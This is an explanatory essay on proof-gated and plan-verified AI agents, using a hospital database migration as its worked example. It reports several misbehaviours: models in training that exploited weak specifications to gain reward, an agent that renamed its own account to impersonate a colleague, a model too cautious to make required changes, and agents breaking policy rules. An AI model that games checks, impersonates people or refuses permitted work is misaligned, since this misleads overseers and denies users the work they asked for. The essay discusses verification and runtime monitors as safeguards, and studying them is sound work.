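Even without shared lemmas, differences between tasks are enough to break the product. Suppose half of all hospitals have tidy databases, on which the agent certifies every batch, and half have messy ones, on which p is 0.8. The average p is 0.9, and 0.9^20 is 12 percent. But the agent completes every tidy migration and about 1 percent of the messy ones, so overall it completes

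(1^20 + 0.8^20) / 2 ≈ 51 percent.

The average of p^n over many tasks is at least the average p raised to the power n, by Jensen's inequality, because the curve of p^n against p bends upwards. For two steps, the gap equals the variance of p, which is only 0.01 here (82 percent against 81). The gap grows for longer tasks, because the average p raised to the power n shrinks towards zero while the true average levels off at 50 percent, the share of databases on which the agent never fails.

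Unequal steps within a single task slightly lower the chance of finishing it. If every hospital had ten batches at p = 1 and ten at 0.8, each migration would have a 0.8^10, or 11 percent, chance of succeeding. The same mix of batches gives an overall success rate of 51 percent only when each hospital's batches are all easy or all hard.

Early results are very informative when tasks differ like this. After ten certified batches in a row, there is a 90 percent chance that the database is tidy, and the agent has a 91 percent chance of finishing the other ten. Multiplying average success rates would give 35 percent. A single failure shows that the database is messy, and a high average across hospitals is then no reason to expect success. Zhao's objection to the evidence for falling risk rests on the same kind of selection.

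Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *APIFlow-Bench* that real tasks can differ this much, though their agents use no proofs. They ran each of 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling simulated web services. No model passed more than 89 percent of its runs. If every task had been equally hard, a model at that level would have passed all five runs on 56 percent of the tasks. The most consistent model did so on 86 percent, so it failed on mostly the same tasks each time.

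### Whether more attempts help

*WybeCoder* reports that solve rates on verified programs kept rising, with no plateau, as computation grew by several orders of magnitude, whereas repeating the same search may achieve little if failures cluster because an agent is missing one idea. With 16 independent attempts of up to 32 rounds each, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1 percent of one benchmark (counting specifications it proved could not be satisfied) and 62.1 percent of another.

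Those rates are averages over separate tasks, but a long task succeeds only if every part does. In the same study, the models could not verify three sorting algorithms whole, so the researchers split each one into three routines and tried again. The system verified all three Heapsort routines using 357 subagents, copies of the model that each work on one piece. For Quicksort and Mergesort, it verified two of the three routines and failed on the hardest. In total, it verified seven of the nine routines but only one of the three algorithms.

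In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the best agent, GPT-5.5, gained far more from higher reasoning effort than from extra time. It completed 25 repositories in the first 45 minutes and only two more in the remaining 45. The higher reasoning setting cost about three times as much as the default. It raised the share of proved specifications from 65 to 87 percent, while the number of completed repositories rose from 2 to 27. Only six of the 16 unfinished repositories were within five specifications of completion. GPT-5.5 finished six of the 16 when it received the code and had only to write proofs. No agent finished the other ten, with or without the code provided, and those ten accounted for 23 percent of total spending.

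Agents sometimes repeat a search when they would do better to change what they are trying to prove. In one repository, Claude Opus 4.8 tried different proofs of the same lemma in 16 separate scratch files, without changing the statement. The lemma was that a function the agent had written always agrees with one supplied by the benchmark. The agent could have rewritten its own function to copy the supplied definition, which would have made the proof trivial.

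Three agents did make a change of this kind on a repository for the assignment problem, which is to find the lowest-cost way to match, say, workers to jobs. With the original code, a 409-line algorithm, they could prove only 12 of the 19 specifications. They replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible matching, and proved all 19. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) also reports a gain from changing the form of the search. A system that broke problems into subgoals and revised its proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

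### A library in which an agent proved everything

In some domains p is already very high. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. They then had Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary coding tool, try to prove the lemmas again one at a time. After each failure, the agent saw the checker's error message and the remaining goal. It proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, in a field where a single lemma can take an expert days.

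The agent proved 79.2 percent of the lemmas at the first attempt, so without retries it would have proved about four in a row on average before failing. The hardest lemma took 28 retries, just under the limit of 30. If every attempt had had a 79.2 percent chance of success, the hardest lemma should have needed only five or six, so a few lemmas were evidently much harder than the rest.

Even a perfect record over 4,257 lemmas leaves some doubt about whether the agent can finish very long tasks. If the agent could not prove one lemma in 1,400, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of proving all 4,257. At that failure rate, it would finish a task of 1,000 independent steps only 49 percent of the time.

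The agent also had help that most agents lack, because human experts had written the statements, all known to be provable, and ordered them so that the agent could use earlier lemmas to prove later ones. Finding such intermediate statements is much of the work in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. A failure on one Iris lemma would not have stopped the agent from attempting the next, so the result describes 4,257 separate tasks with a very high p, which is a weaker achievement than completing one unbroken chain.

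Iris's original proofs are public, but Kan and colleagues also tested the agent on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation into Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed. The agent proved all of them, 90.3 percent at the first attempt. The original library covers the same material in 49 larger lemmas, and the agent proved 75.5 percent of those at the first attempt. Multiplying the rates gives a 0.06 percent chance of proving all 72 smaller lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 0.0001 percent for the 49 larger ones, so the higher success rate on the smaller lemmas more than offsets their greater number. Some of that difference may be due to the change of language.

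### From programs to actions

Proofs about software cover every input the specification allows, but nothing the specification leaves out. The program that tries every matching would be far too slow to use, yet it satisfies all 19 of its specifications because none of them mentions speed. Tan saw a worse version of this when rewarding models in training for every program that passed the checker. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Careful people write flawed specifications too. Ye and colleagues found 38 across nine repositories before releasing their benchmark.

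Flaws of this kind also affect many steps at once. If the hospital's model of its old database leaves out the allergy field, all 20 proofs will ignore allergies and offer no more protection against this error than one proof would. The agent may then certify every batch while losing that field from all of them.

An agent working in an organisation also acts on beliefs that no proof covers. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems without proof gates. The original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through a run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence of the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In another case they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own account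 "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. If the agent had permission to edit accounts and send messages, a gate that checked only permissions would have approved both actions.

The best evidence on long chains of actions is encouraging, but it doesn't apply directly to agents that need proofs. In tests by Wan and colleagues, models completed 74.4 percent of chains of 20 subtasks, compared with the 41.4 percent expected if subtasks succeeded or failed independently. One likely reason is that models that complete the early parts of a chain also tend to complete the later ones. Another is that the grading checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs typically made only 14 calls for the 20 subtasks. A proof-gated agent can't skip proofs in this way if its task needs every one.

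The agents in the software benchmarks also had the advantage that nothing they wrote took effect until the end. If a later proof needed something from an earlier function, they could change that function. But the hospital's agent runs each script as soon as the verifier accepts its proof. By the time batch 12 turns out to need unique patient numbers, batch 3 is already in the new database.

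## Certifying a whole plan before the first step

Suppose that two patients in batch 3 share a number, and that no later script may change a record already in the new database. Once the agent has moved batch 3, no script for batch 12 can have a valid proof, so the agent will stall there however long the hospital lets it search.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state that the agent reaches by certified steps but from which it can't certify any useful next step, however long it searches. The term comes from automated planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines a dead end as a reachable state from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. A proof-gated agent can have more dead ends than this definition covers, because it can't use a sequence that would work unless it can prove that the steps are acceptable.

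The hospital's agent enters its dead end at batch 3 but stalls only at batch 12. Batches 4 to 11 go through with valid proofs, so certified progress rises from three batches to 11 even though the agent can no longer finish the task. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of planning benchmarks, describes the same problem at an airport. Two planes move towards each other along a single line, and neither can change direction. Other planes can still move, so a program can make many more legal moves before it detects that the task is impossible.

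Designers could strengthen the condition so that each proof must also show that the step doesn't lead to a dead end. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) gives a procedure for finding dead ends when an action can have several outcomes. It removes every action that might lead to a known dead end, marks as dead ends all states from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. This finds all the dead ends and nothing else, counting a state as a dead end if the goal can be reached from it only by luck.

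The procedure goes through every state, and a hospital database has far too many for that. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) notes that identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method is fast on every large case. The natural way to prove that a state isn't a dead end is to present a plan that works from there. An agent with such a plan could certify all of it before taking the first step.

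### Plans that are worse than the fallback when half finished

A step-by-step gate can also block a task that the agent would almost certainly finish. This is an inference from Fallenstein and Soares's target theorem, not a result in their paper.

Suppose that a migration has two steps. Leaving the records alone, which is the fallback, is worth 0 to the hospital. A migration that stops after step one is worth −5, and a finished one is worth +10. (Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the 2014 design, these values become 1/3, 0 and 1.)

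Before step one, the agent has to prove that taking the step is worth at least 0. That depends on what happens next. If the agent goes on to certify step two, the hospital gets +10, and if it doesn't, the agent falls back and leaves the hospital at −5. With a chance p of certifying step two, step one is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive whenever p is above 1/3. At p = 0.95 it is 9.25, so the agent ought to start.

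But to use that figure in a proof, the agent would have to prove something about p, which depends on the suggester, and the design deliberately assumes nothing about the suggester. If the agent can prove only that it will take this step and at worst fall back at the next, the value it can prove is −5. It must therefore refuse step one every time, even if its suggester is excellent.

The agent's own safety guarantee doesn't solve this problem. It guarantees only that from step two the agent will do at least as well as its fallback, which is worth −5 after step one. An agent that reasons this way can only follow paths on which stopping never becomes worse than it was before.

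A proof about the whole plan removes the obstacle. The target theorem puts no limit on the size of an action, so the suggester can propose a program that performs both steps without asking for another proof in between. If the program is sure to finish, the agent only has to prove that 10 ≥ 0. If step two instead has a known probability f of failing and leaving the hospital at −5, the plan still beats the fallback as long as f is below 2/3. The agent does need a model of the tools from which it can prove a bound on f.

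The agent also has to go through with the plan. If it pauses after step one to certify a new plan and can't, it is back at −5, unless it has kept the old certified plan as a backup.

### How Soteria checks a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) tested whole-plan verification on AI agents that do customer service and office work. For each kind of work, a language model turns the written policy into tool contracts and rules about sequences of calls, which people then check. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 rules. The researchers still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited the results.

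For each request, a language model writes a plan as a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and has a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether the agent may take that transition. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. Under the plan, the agent looks up the reservation and calculates how long ago the customer made it. The agent cancels the reservation if it was made at most 24 hours ago and otherwise declines the request.

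Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a language with an automatic program verifier, and checks three things before the agent calls any tool:

- Every call meets the tool's precondition, given what the plan has established by that point.
- The plan can't get stuck. The agent must be able to reach every state, and the guards on the way out of a state must cover every case. If one guard in the example read "less than 24 hours" and the other "more than 24", a reservation made exactly 24 hours ago would have nowhere to go, and Soteria would reject the plan.
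- Every path through the plan obeys every policy rule.

The example plan violates the airline's policy, which allows a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. No path in the plan includes that check. To find such errors, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results. In terms of the log, the rule requires every cancellation to come after a check of the same reservation showing that no part of the trip has been flown. Dafny can't prove this for the example, so the planner receives an error identifying the broken rule and tries again.

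Rules can also require a later action. One of the benchmarks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate that checks only the next call can block a write, but it can't ensure that the agent reads the file afterwards. A proof about the whole plan can establish that every path to completion includes the read.

The planner gets up to eight retries. If it still has no fully verified plan, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one, so in its usual mode it isn't strictly a proof-gated agent. The model that carries out the plan sees it as a flowchart and may depart from it. A runtime monitor therefore compares each proposed call with the actual log and blocks any that would break a rule. (There is a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls in them, but the experiments used the flowchart.)

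A plan can pass the progress check without finishing the task. It may end in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue. Soteria doesn't compare the value of halting with the value of never starting, so it would accept a plan that moves seven batches and then halts, unless a rule forbids this. The hospital could add a rule that every migration that starts must finish. Because the rules have to hold at halting states too, a plan that might stop halfway would then fail verification.

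### What verified plans achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. The Toolathlon tasks they used mostly involved files, documents and a command line. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. They compared Soteria with the same models running unguarded and with three existing guards that check actions one at a time.

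| Success rate, best alternative → Soteria | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria's agents were the only ones that broke no rules. This is not very surprising, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The more interesting result is that their success rates averaged 1.7 times those of the best alternative.

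Some of that lead comes from the strict scoring. GPT-5.4-mini with a guard called AgentSpec also completed 60 percent of the airline tasks, but broke rules in a sixth of those it completed. In a repeat of that comparison with five runs and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Soteria's lead with Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks doesn't depend on counting violations as failures. Without a guard, the model completed only 54 percent of the tasks even when violations were ignored, and the other guards lowered that figure. It fell short mainly because it was too cautious. In one task, it looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that called for one, but did so every time with Soteria, because the plan specified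 which change to make and when. A plan can help in this way even without any proof about it.

The researchers also added Soteria's components one at a time, on the airline tasks with two of the models. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 44 percent of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 32 percent. Verifying the plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate to 46 percent, one more task out of 50, and left Gemini's at 32. Violations fell only slightly, from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini. Adding reusable subplans then raised the success rates to 50 and 38 percent, and adding the runtime monitor raised them to 60 and 62 percent.

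Verification alone probably achieved so little because a proof about a plan applies only if the agent follows the plan, and these agents didn't have to. AgentSpec, which is a monitor without a plan, did about as well as the verified plans without a monitor, reaching 50 and 36 percent on the same tasks. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because an agent whose call is blocked can look at the plan for another way forward. None of the tested versions combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so the experiment can't show how much of the final gain needed a proof.

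On Toolathlon, Soteria's agents obeyed every rule but finished only four to eight of the 43 tasks. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without a violation. The tasks are evidently hard for these models with or without verification, and newer models would probably do better. Still, Toolathlon has the longest tasks of the benchmarks, and Soteria's agents left the most work undone there.

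Even Soteria's plans don't always cover a whole task. In the customer-service benchmarks, the planner writes a new plan each time the customer replies, because the customer's later requests aren't known in advance. A fully verified plan could therefore leave the agent unable to meet the next request. The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost about 12 cents, compared with 3 cents unguarded. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent for all four models.

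### What a plan proof takes for granted

Certifying the whole plan first is attractive mainly because an agent that can't certify its plan hasn't started it, so nothing is left half finished. But the proof has to rely on predictions of what each tool will do. A step-by-step gate like the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues also needs a model of its tools, but the agent sees the result of one call before it has to prove anything about the next.

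Soteria compares the result of each call with the tool's contract and aborts if they disagree, because the plan's proof is then no longer reliable. An abort after step one of the two-step migration leaves the hospital at −5. Certifying the plan first protects the hospital from a failed proof search but not from a tool that violates its contract. If each call has an independent 99 percent chance of behaving as modelled, a plan with 20 calls runs to the end 82 percent of the time.

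*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to verify workflows in which most steps are calls to a language model, the least predictable tool in many plans. Every step has a precondition and a postcondition, and before the workflow runs, Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever later ones need. The proof rests on an assumption called LLMExec, which says that if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. This is weaker than assuming that the model will produce such a result. The chances of success therefore still multiply across steps when the workflow runs. If the model succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently at each step, a fully verified workflow with 20 such steps works 36 percent of the time.

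Such proofs catch real mistakes in plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 workflows for answering multiple-choice questions about AI papers, and 21 failed verification. When the researchers removed the rules about the workflow as a whole, only eight still failed, so 13 had faults that the other checks missed. In one faulty workflow, the model judged the answer options one after another and could see its earlier verdicts, although the judgments were supposed to be independent.

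Workflows that passed verification also worked better in use. The researchers randomly chose three that passed and three that failed, and had five models use them on 50 software problems that would typically take a human engineer more than an hour. The models solved 58.27 percent with the verified workflows and 43.47 percent with the others. The sample of workflows is small, and those that passed typically also had well-structured retry loops and more precisely specified variables. The result suggests that verification helps identify good plans. But a verified plan can still be far from a finished task, since the models failed about 42 percent of the problems even with verified workflows.

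### How long the verified plans are

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. It puts long tasks, such as software engineering or open-ended work on the web, at 50 to more than 500 actions and considers them beyond current methods. One reason is that model checking, a common technique, explores the states a system can reach, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Another is that most agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check.

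The range describes what researchers had tried, not a proven limit. The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before Soteria appeared. Dafny can avoid the exponential growth by using formulas to reason about whole sets of states instead of visiting each state, although its automatic search may not find a proof. But Soteria doesn't provide evidence of much longer plans. When its planner had to write each airline plan in one piece, the median plan had 11 states.

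The survey also gives a far larger figure, 5,000 nodes, for static checks of workflow graphs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), the source of this figure, describes a tool that extracts a graph of possible steps from an agent's code. The tool looks for structural faults, such as a step that drafts an email but has no connection to the step that sends it. It can also check rules about order, such as one requiring a human to review a draft. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second.

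The tool is fast because it mostly follows connections. It can establish that a path to the exit exists, but not that the data will allow the agent to take it. It also can't establish that the steps do their work correctly. The 18 example workflows in the study had only 5 to 12 nodes each. A hospital could use such a tool to find out whether its migration workflow has a step with no way out, but not whether batch 3 will make batch 12 impossible.

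Longer plans also need longer models of the world, which are easy to get wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. A verifier would not have detected the errors in meaning, so it could have proved a plan correct for the wrong problem. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better.

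### One large proof or many small ones

Asking for one proof of the whole plan instead of 20 separate proofs doesn't make an agent less likely to fail, because combining the parts doesn't make any of them easier to find. Suppose the proof for the hospital's whole plan has 20 parts, one for each batch, and the suggester has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each part. It then finds the complete proof 0.95^20, or 36 percent, of the time, which is also how often it would find all 20 separate proofs.

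The plan's proof may well be harder to find, because it has to cover outcomes that never occur. Suppose that each of ten steps can turn out in two ways, and that the agent has to continue differently after each. A step-by-step agent proves ten statements, all about the path it follows, while a complete plan could have up to 1,023 different steps to verify. Soteria reduces this number by letting branches rejoin, but its planner still verified only 38 of 60 plans when it wrote them in one piece. That is about the success rate of a task with 11 independent steps that each have a 96 percent chance of success.

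The plan's proof is sometimes easier to find. A single lemma might show that the migration script is correct for any batch, so that all 20 parts succeed or fail together. The planner can also still change the early steps, for example by having batch 3 assign unique patient numbers. If the half-finished plan is worse than the fallback, the step-by-step agent may be unable to certify even step one.

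Certifying the whole plan first can make failure much less harmful, even if it doesn't improve the agent's chance of finishing. Suppose again that an untouched database is worth 0, an unfinished migration −5 and a finished one +10, now with 20 batches. Suppose also that the step-by-step agent only has to prove that no record is lost or altered, so it is allowed to start. It finishes 36 percent of the time, stalls before moving anything 5 percent of the time, and leaves an unfinished migration the other 59 percent. The average outcome for the hospital is worth about 0.6. If an agent that certifies the whole plan first also has a 36 percent chance of finishing, its average is about 3.6, because its failures leave the database untouched. It would match the step-by-step agent's average even if it could certify its plan only 6 percent of the time.

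The comparison reverses when each batch is useful by itself. An agent that certifies the whole plan first moves about seven batches on average, because it moves either all 20 or none. An agent that stops at its first failure moves about 12, and one that skips failures moves 19.

Retries favour small proofs unless the planner keeps the parts that already work. With up to two independent searches for each batch, an agent has a 95 percent chance of certifying all 20 batches and needs at most 40 searches. If it instead restarts the entire proof whenever any part fails, it needs up to seven attempts, or 140 searches, for about the same chance. A planner that saves the finished parts and repairs only the broken ones also needs at most 40 searches, and it can complete them before the hospital moves any records.

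## Reusing subplans that are already certified

A planner that saves the finished parts of a proof can reuse them. Suppose the hospital's 20 batches are of three kinds: patient details, prescriptions and test results. The suggester could write one script for prescriptions and prove that it correctly moves any prescription batch that meets certain conditions. The script is then a certified subplan, a reusable sequence of steps with an accepted proof that it satisfies its contract.

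The agent stores the script with its contract and proof. To use the script in a new plan, it needs only the contract. It proves that the precondition holds where the plan calls the script, then assumes the postcondition. Soteria, He and colleagues' plan-verifying system, treats subplans this way, like any other tool. For example, when a customer asks to cancel a reservation and get a refund, the planner writes a short plan that calls a cancellation subplan and then a refund subplan.

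The cancellation contract guarantees only that the reservation is either cancelled or unchanged, because the airline's policy may forbid the cancellation. The parent plan therefore needs a branch for each case. A policy rule may also link a call inside one subplan to a call inside another. The verifier doesn't have access to either call when it checks the parent plan, so the contracts must include the information needed to check the rule.

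### How two subplans join

The rule for joining subplans comes from Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. The notation {P} A {Q} means that if P holds before program A runs, and A finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The composition rule, in a form that allows the two contracts to differ where they meet, is:

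if {P} A {Q} and {Q′} B {R}, and Q implies Q′, then {P} A; B {R}.

"A; B" means running A and then B. Let A be the script that moves the patients in batch 3, and B the script that moves their prescriptions in batch 12. We ignore the batches in between for now.

- P: the patients in batch 3 are in the old database.
- Q: those patients are in the new database, with nothing lost or altered.
- Q′: every patient named in batch 12 is in the new database, and no two patients there share a number.
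- R: every prescription in batch 12 is in the new database, attached to the right patient.

Each script has a valid proof, but the contracts can't be combined because Q implies only the first half of Q′. The suggester has to add to Q that no two patients in the new database share a number. That may require a stronger P, for example that the old numbers were unique, or a different script that assigns new ones. Once Q implies Q′, the rule gives the result for both batches together, and nobody has to examine the scripts again.

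In the real migration, eight other batches come between these two. The patient numbers have to stay unique through all eight, so each of their contracts must also guarantee that its script creates no duplicates. This is probably easy to prove for a batch of test results, but the suggester has to think to include it. A contract that omits what its script leaves unchanged is of little use to a caller nine batches later.

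### What reuse gains

Without reuse, the agent needs 20 hard proofs and finishes 36 percent of the time. With three kinds of batch, it needs only three hard proofs, plus a check for each of the 20 batches that the precondition holds. If each hard proof still has a 0.95 chance of success, each check has a 0.99 chance, and all are independent, the agent finishes with probability

0.95³ × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.857 × 0.818 ≈ 0.70.

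| Case (20 batches) | Hard proofs | Chance of passing each check | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 20 | no separate check | 36% |
| Three kinds of batch | 3 | 0.99 | 70% |
| Ten kinds | 10 | 0.99 | 49% |
| Every batch different | 20 | 0.99 | 29% |
| Three kinds, hard checks | 3 | 0.95 | 31% |

In the last two cases, reuse makes things worse. A proof about a particular batch already covers that batch's circumstances, whereas a general proof leaves them to a separate check that can fail. If each check succeeds 99 percent of the time, reuse helps for up to 16 kinds of batch. With three kinds, it helps as long as each check succeeds more than about 95.7 percent of the time.

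A general proof may also be harder to find, since it has to cover batches that the hospital doesn't have. With three kinds and checks at 0.99, reuse would still help as long as the chance of finding each general proof stayed above 0.76.

On longer tasks, the risk of a failed check also compounds. With 100 batches of three kinds, the agent finishes 31 percent of the time with reuse and 0.6 percent without it, but with 500 batches it finishes less than 1 percent of the time even with reuse. The completion rate stops falling as batches are added only if the checks never fail, which is possible for some preconditions. For example, an ordinary program can check whether any number occurs twice in a batch, so this check requires no proof search and fails only if the precondition is false. If every precondition could be checked this way and were always true, the agent would finish 86 percent of the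 time, regardless of the number of batches.

When each batch is useful by itself, reuse doesn't help on average, because an agent that skips failures moves 18.8 batches with reuse and 19 without. But reuse makes failures cluster. If the agent can't find the proof for prescriptions, every batch of prescriptions stays in the old database, and if it can, nearly all of them move. This clustering helps when the hospital needs all 20 batches, because it makes moving all of them more likely. The agent can also look for the three hard proofs before it moves anything, so the old database is still intact if it fails to find one.

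### How much Soteria's library helped

He et al. measured the effect of a subplan library on airline customer service, with GPT-5.4-mini as the planner. In one version of the test, the planner could call certified subplans. In the other, it had to write each plan in one piece.

| | With subplans | Without subplans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans fully verified | 65 of 68 | 38 of 60 |
| Verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
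| Median plan size | 8 states | 11 states |

The totals differ because each customer reply needs a new plan, and the conversations varied in length.

Much of the gap came from the retries. With subplans, the planner repaired 32 of the 35 plans that had failed at first, compared with only 24 of 46 without them. Without subplans, plans typically kept breaking policy rules from one attempt to the next, because fixing a violation meant redesigning the plan. The subplan library made plans shorter, and the remaining failures were mainly plans that didn't parse or compile, which a planner can usually correct from the error message.

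This comparison covers one model in one domain, and airline service suits the method well because customers keep asking for the same few procedures. The subplans also existed before the test, so the figures leave out the work of certifying them. The extra verified plans made little difference to customers. Without the runtime monitor, they raised GPT-5.4-mini's success only slightly, and violations rose from 10 to 12.

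### Libraries for problems that keep changing

Mathematics is a harder test of reuse because each new problem may need a new idea. LEGO-Prover stores the lemmas it proves so that it can use them on later problems. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked for evidence of this reuse on competition problems, using the models of the time. Over three runs, GPT-4o mini found 189 proofs, and its prompts had included 583 different stored lemmas. None of those lemmas appeared word for word in the solutions to more than one problem.

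With stronger models, LEGO-Prover beat a simpler system that had no library when both got the same number of attempts. But each of its attempts cost about six times as much (14 times with o3-mini), and at equal cost the advantage disappeared. The lemmas in its library were too specific to the original problems to help with new ones.

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a newer system that Si also worked on, generalises its lemmas before storing them. It alternates between proving practice problems and revising its lemma library. To revise the library, it groups similar lemmas and prompts a language model for a more general lemma that would help to prove each group. It keeps a new lemma only if it can prove it, and discards lemmas it seldom uses, so the library stays below 100 lemmas.

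DreamProver with Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 181 of 303 problems across six sets covering inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Hilbert, an earlier system that treats each problem separately, proved 136 with the same model. The two systems differ in other ways too, so DreamProver's library may not explain the whole gap. DreamProver also learned a separate library for each field from 100 practice problems in that field, which presumably made the test problems more likely to resemble something it had seen.

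### Chained controllers in robotics

Roboticists had worked on the joining problem long before, using regions of space instead of logical formulas. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) programmed a robot arm to bat a ping-pong ball with a flat paddle, knock it over a beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. No single controller could do all of this, so they used 11. Each had a goal and a domain, the set of positions and velocities from which it could bring the ball to that goal.

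One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain. This is Hoare's condition in geometric form. The first controller's goal is the postcondition Q, the second's domain is the precondition Q′, and the goal lying inside the domain corresponds to "Q implies Q′". The researchers started with the controller that holds the ball at its destination and worked backwards, adding controllers that prepare it, then others that prepare those. The robot finds the domains that contain the ball's current state and uses the corresponding controller closest to the end of the chain, instead of following a stored sequence. If someone deflects the ball, the robot continues from the ball's new state, provided that some domain contains it.

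In theory, the robot could not fail if it started inside these domains. In the first experiment, it succeeded 49 times out of 60. It lost the ball five times at the beam and six times between catching it and holding it still. Burridge and colleagues had estimated the domains from simulations and experiments because they couldn't derive them exactly. They had also assumed that the robot's estimate of the ball's position is always correct, but during a catch the ball meets the paddle again so soon after leaving it that the estimate is sometimes wrong.

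For the second experiment, they added backup controllers with wider domains that they had not shown to be safe. The robot used these only when the ball was outside all the other domains. They also made the domain for catching more cautious. The robot now succeeded 57 times out of 60 and recovered from 52 failed catches, compared with six before. A strict proof gate would have ruled out the backup controllers, except perhaps as part of its fallback, even though they made the robot more reliable. In a third experiment, with wild throws, the robot succeeded only 23 times out of 60 and could reach just 25 of the balls in time. The domains described the state of the ball but not the position of the arm.

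The weak point was finding the domains by trial and error. In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) had a computer certify them instead. Their program plans a path to the goal, designs a controller that follows it, and looks for a "funnel", a region around the path from which the controller is guaranteed to reach the goal. Proving this guarantee requires showing that a certain polynomial is never negative. One way is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which a computer can search for efficiently.

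The program then picks a random starting state. If an existing funnel covers that state, no new proof is necessary. Otherwise, the program plans a path from there to the nearest convenient point on an earlier path and certifies a funnel around the new path. In a pendulum simulation, the funnels around 13 paths covered 1,000 consecutive random starting states. An ordinary planning method without funnels needed a tree of 5,600 points for the same problem, although each certified path took far more computation than one of those points.

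Funnels later worked on real machines. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (2012) reports experiments with a double pendulum that swings itself upright, and describes them as the first hardware test of funnels certified in this way. *PiP-X* (2022) mentions a project that computed funnels in advance and used them to fly a glider through a cluttered space.

Computing funnels is still the bottleneck, according to Jaffar's *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026). Certifying a polynomial of degree six requires finding a matrix with 20 rows if the system has three variables, and one with 455 rows if it has 12, as Jaffar's model of a quadrotor drone does. The certificate also applies only to a polynomial approximation of the machine's motion. Jaffar tested 39,000 points on the edge of each funnel against the exact equations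 and found no violations, which is good evidence but not a proof. Reist, Preiswerk and Tedrake avoided the sum-of-squares computation by estimating funnels from simulations, but those funnels have no formal certificate.

Jaffar's method also makes funnels easier to join. Every funnel has to begin at least as wide as one standard region and end inside a second, smaller one. Any funnel can then follow any other without a separate check, provided their paths meet. Similarly, the hospital could choose one condition, such as "no two patients share a number and every prescription belongs to a patient in the database", and require every script to preserve it. If this made all 20 separate checks unnecessary, the agent would finish 86 percent of the time instead of 70. Each hard proof would have to establish more, but the change would still help as long as each one's chance of success stayed above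 about 0.89.

### Contracts that are too weak

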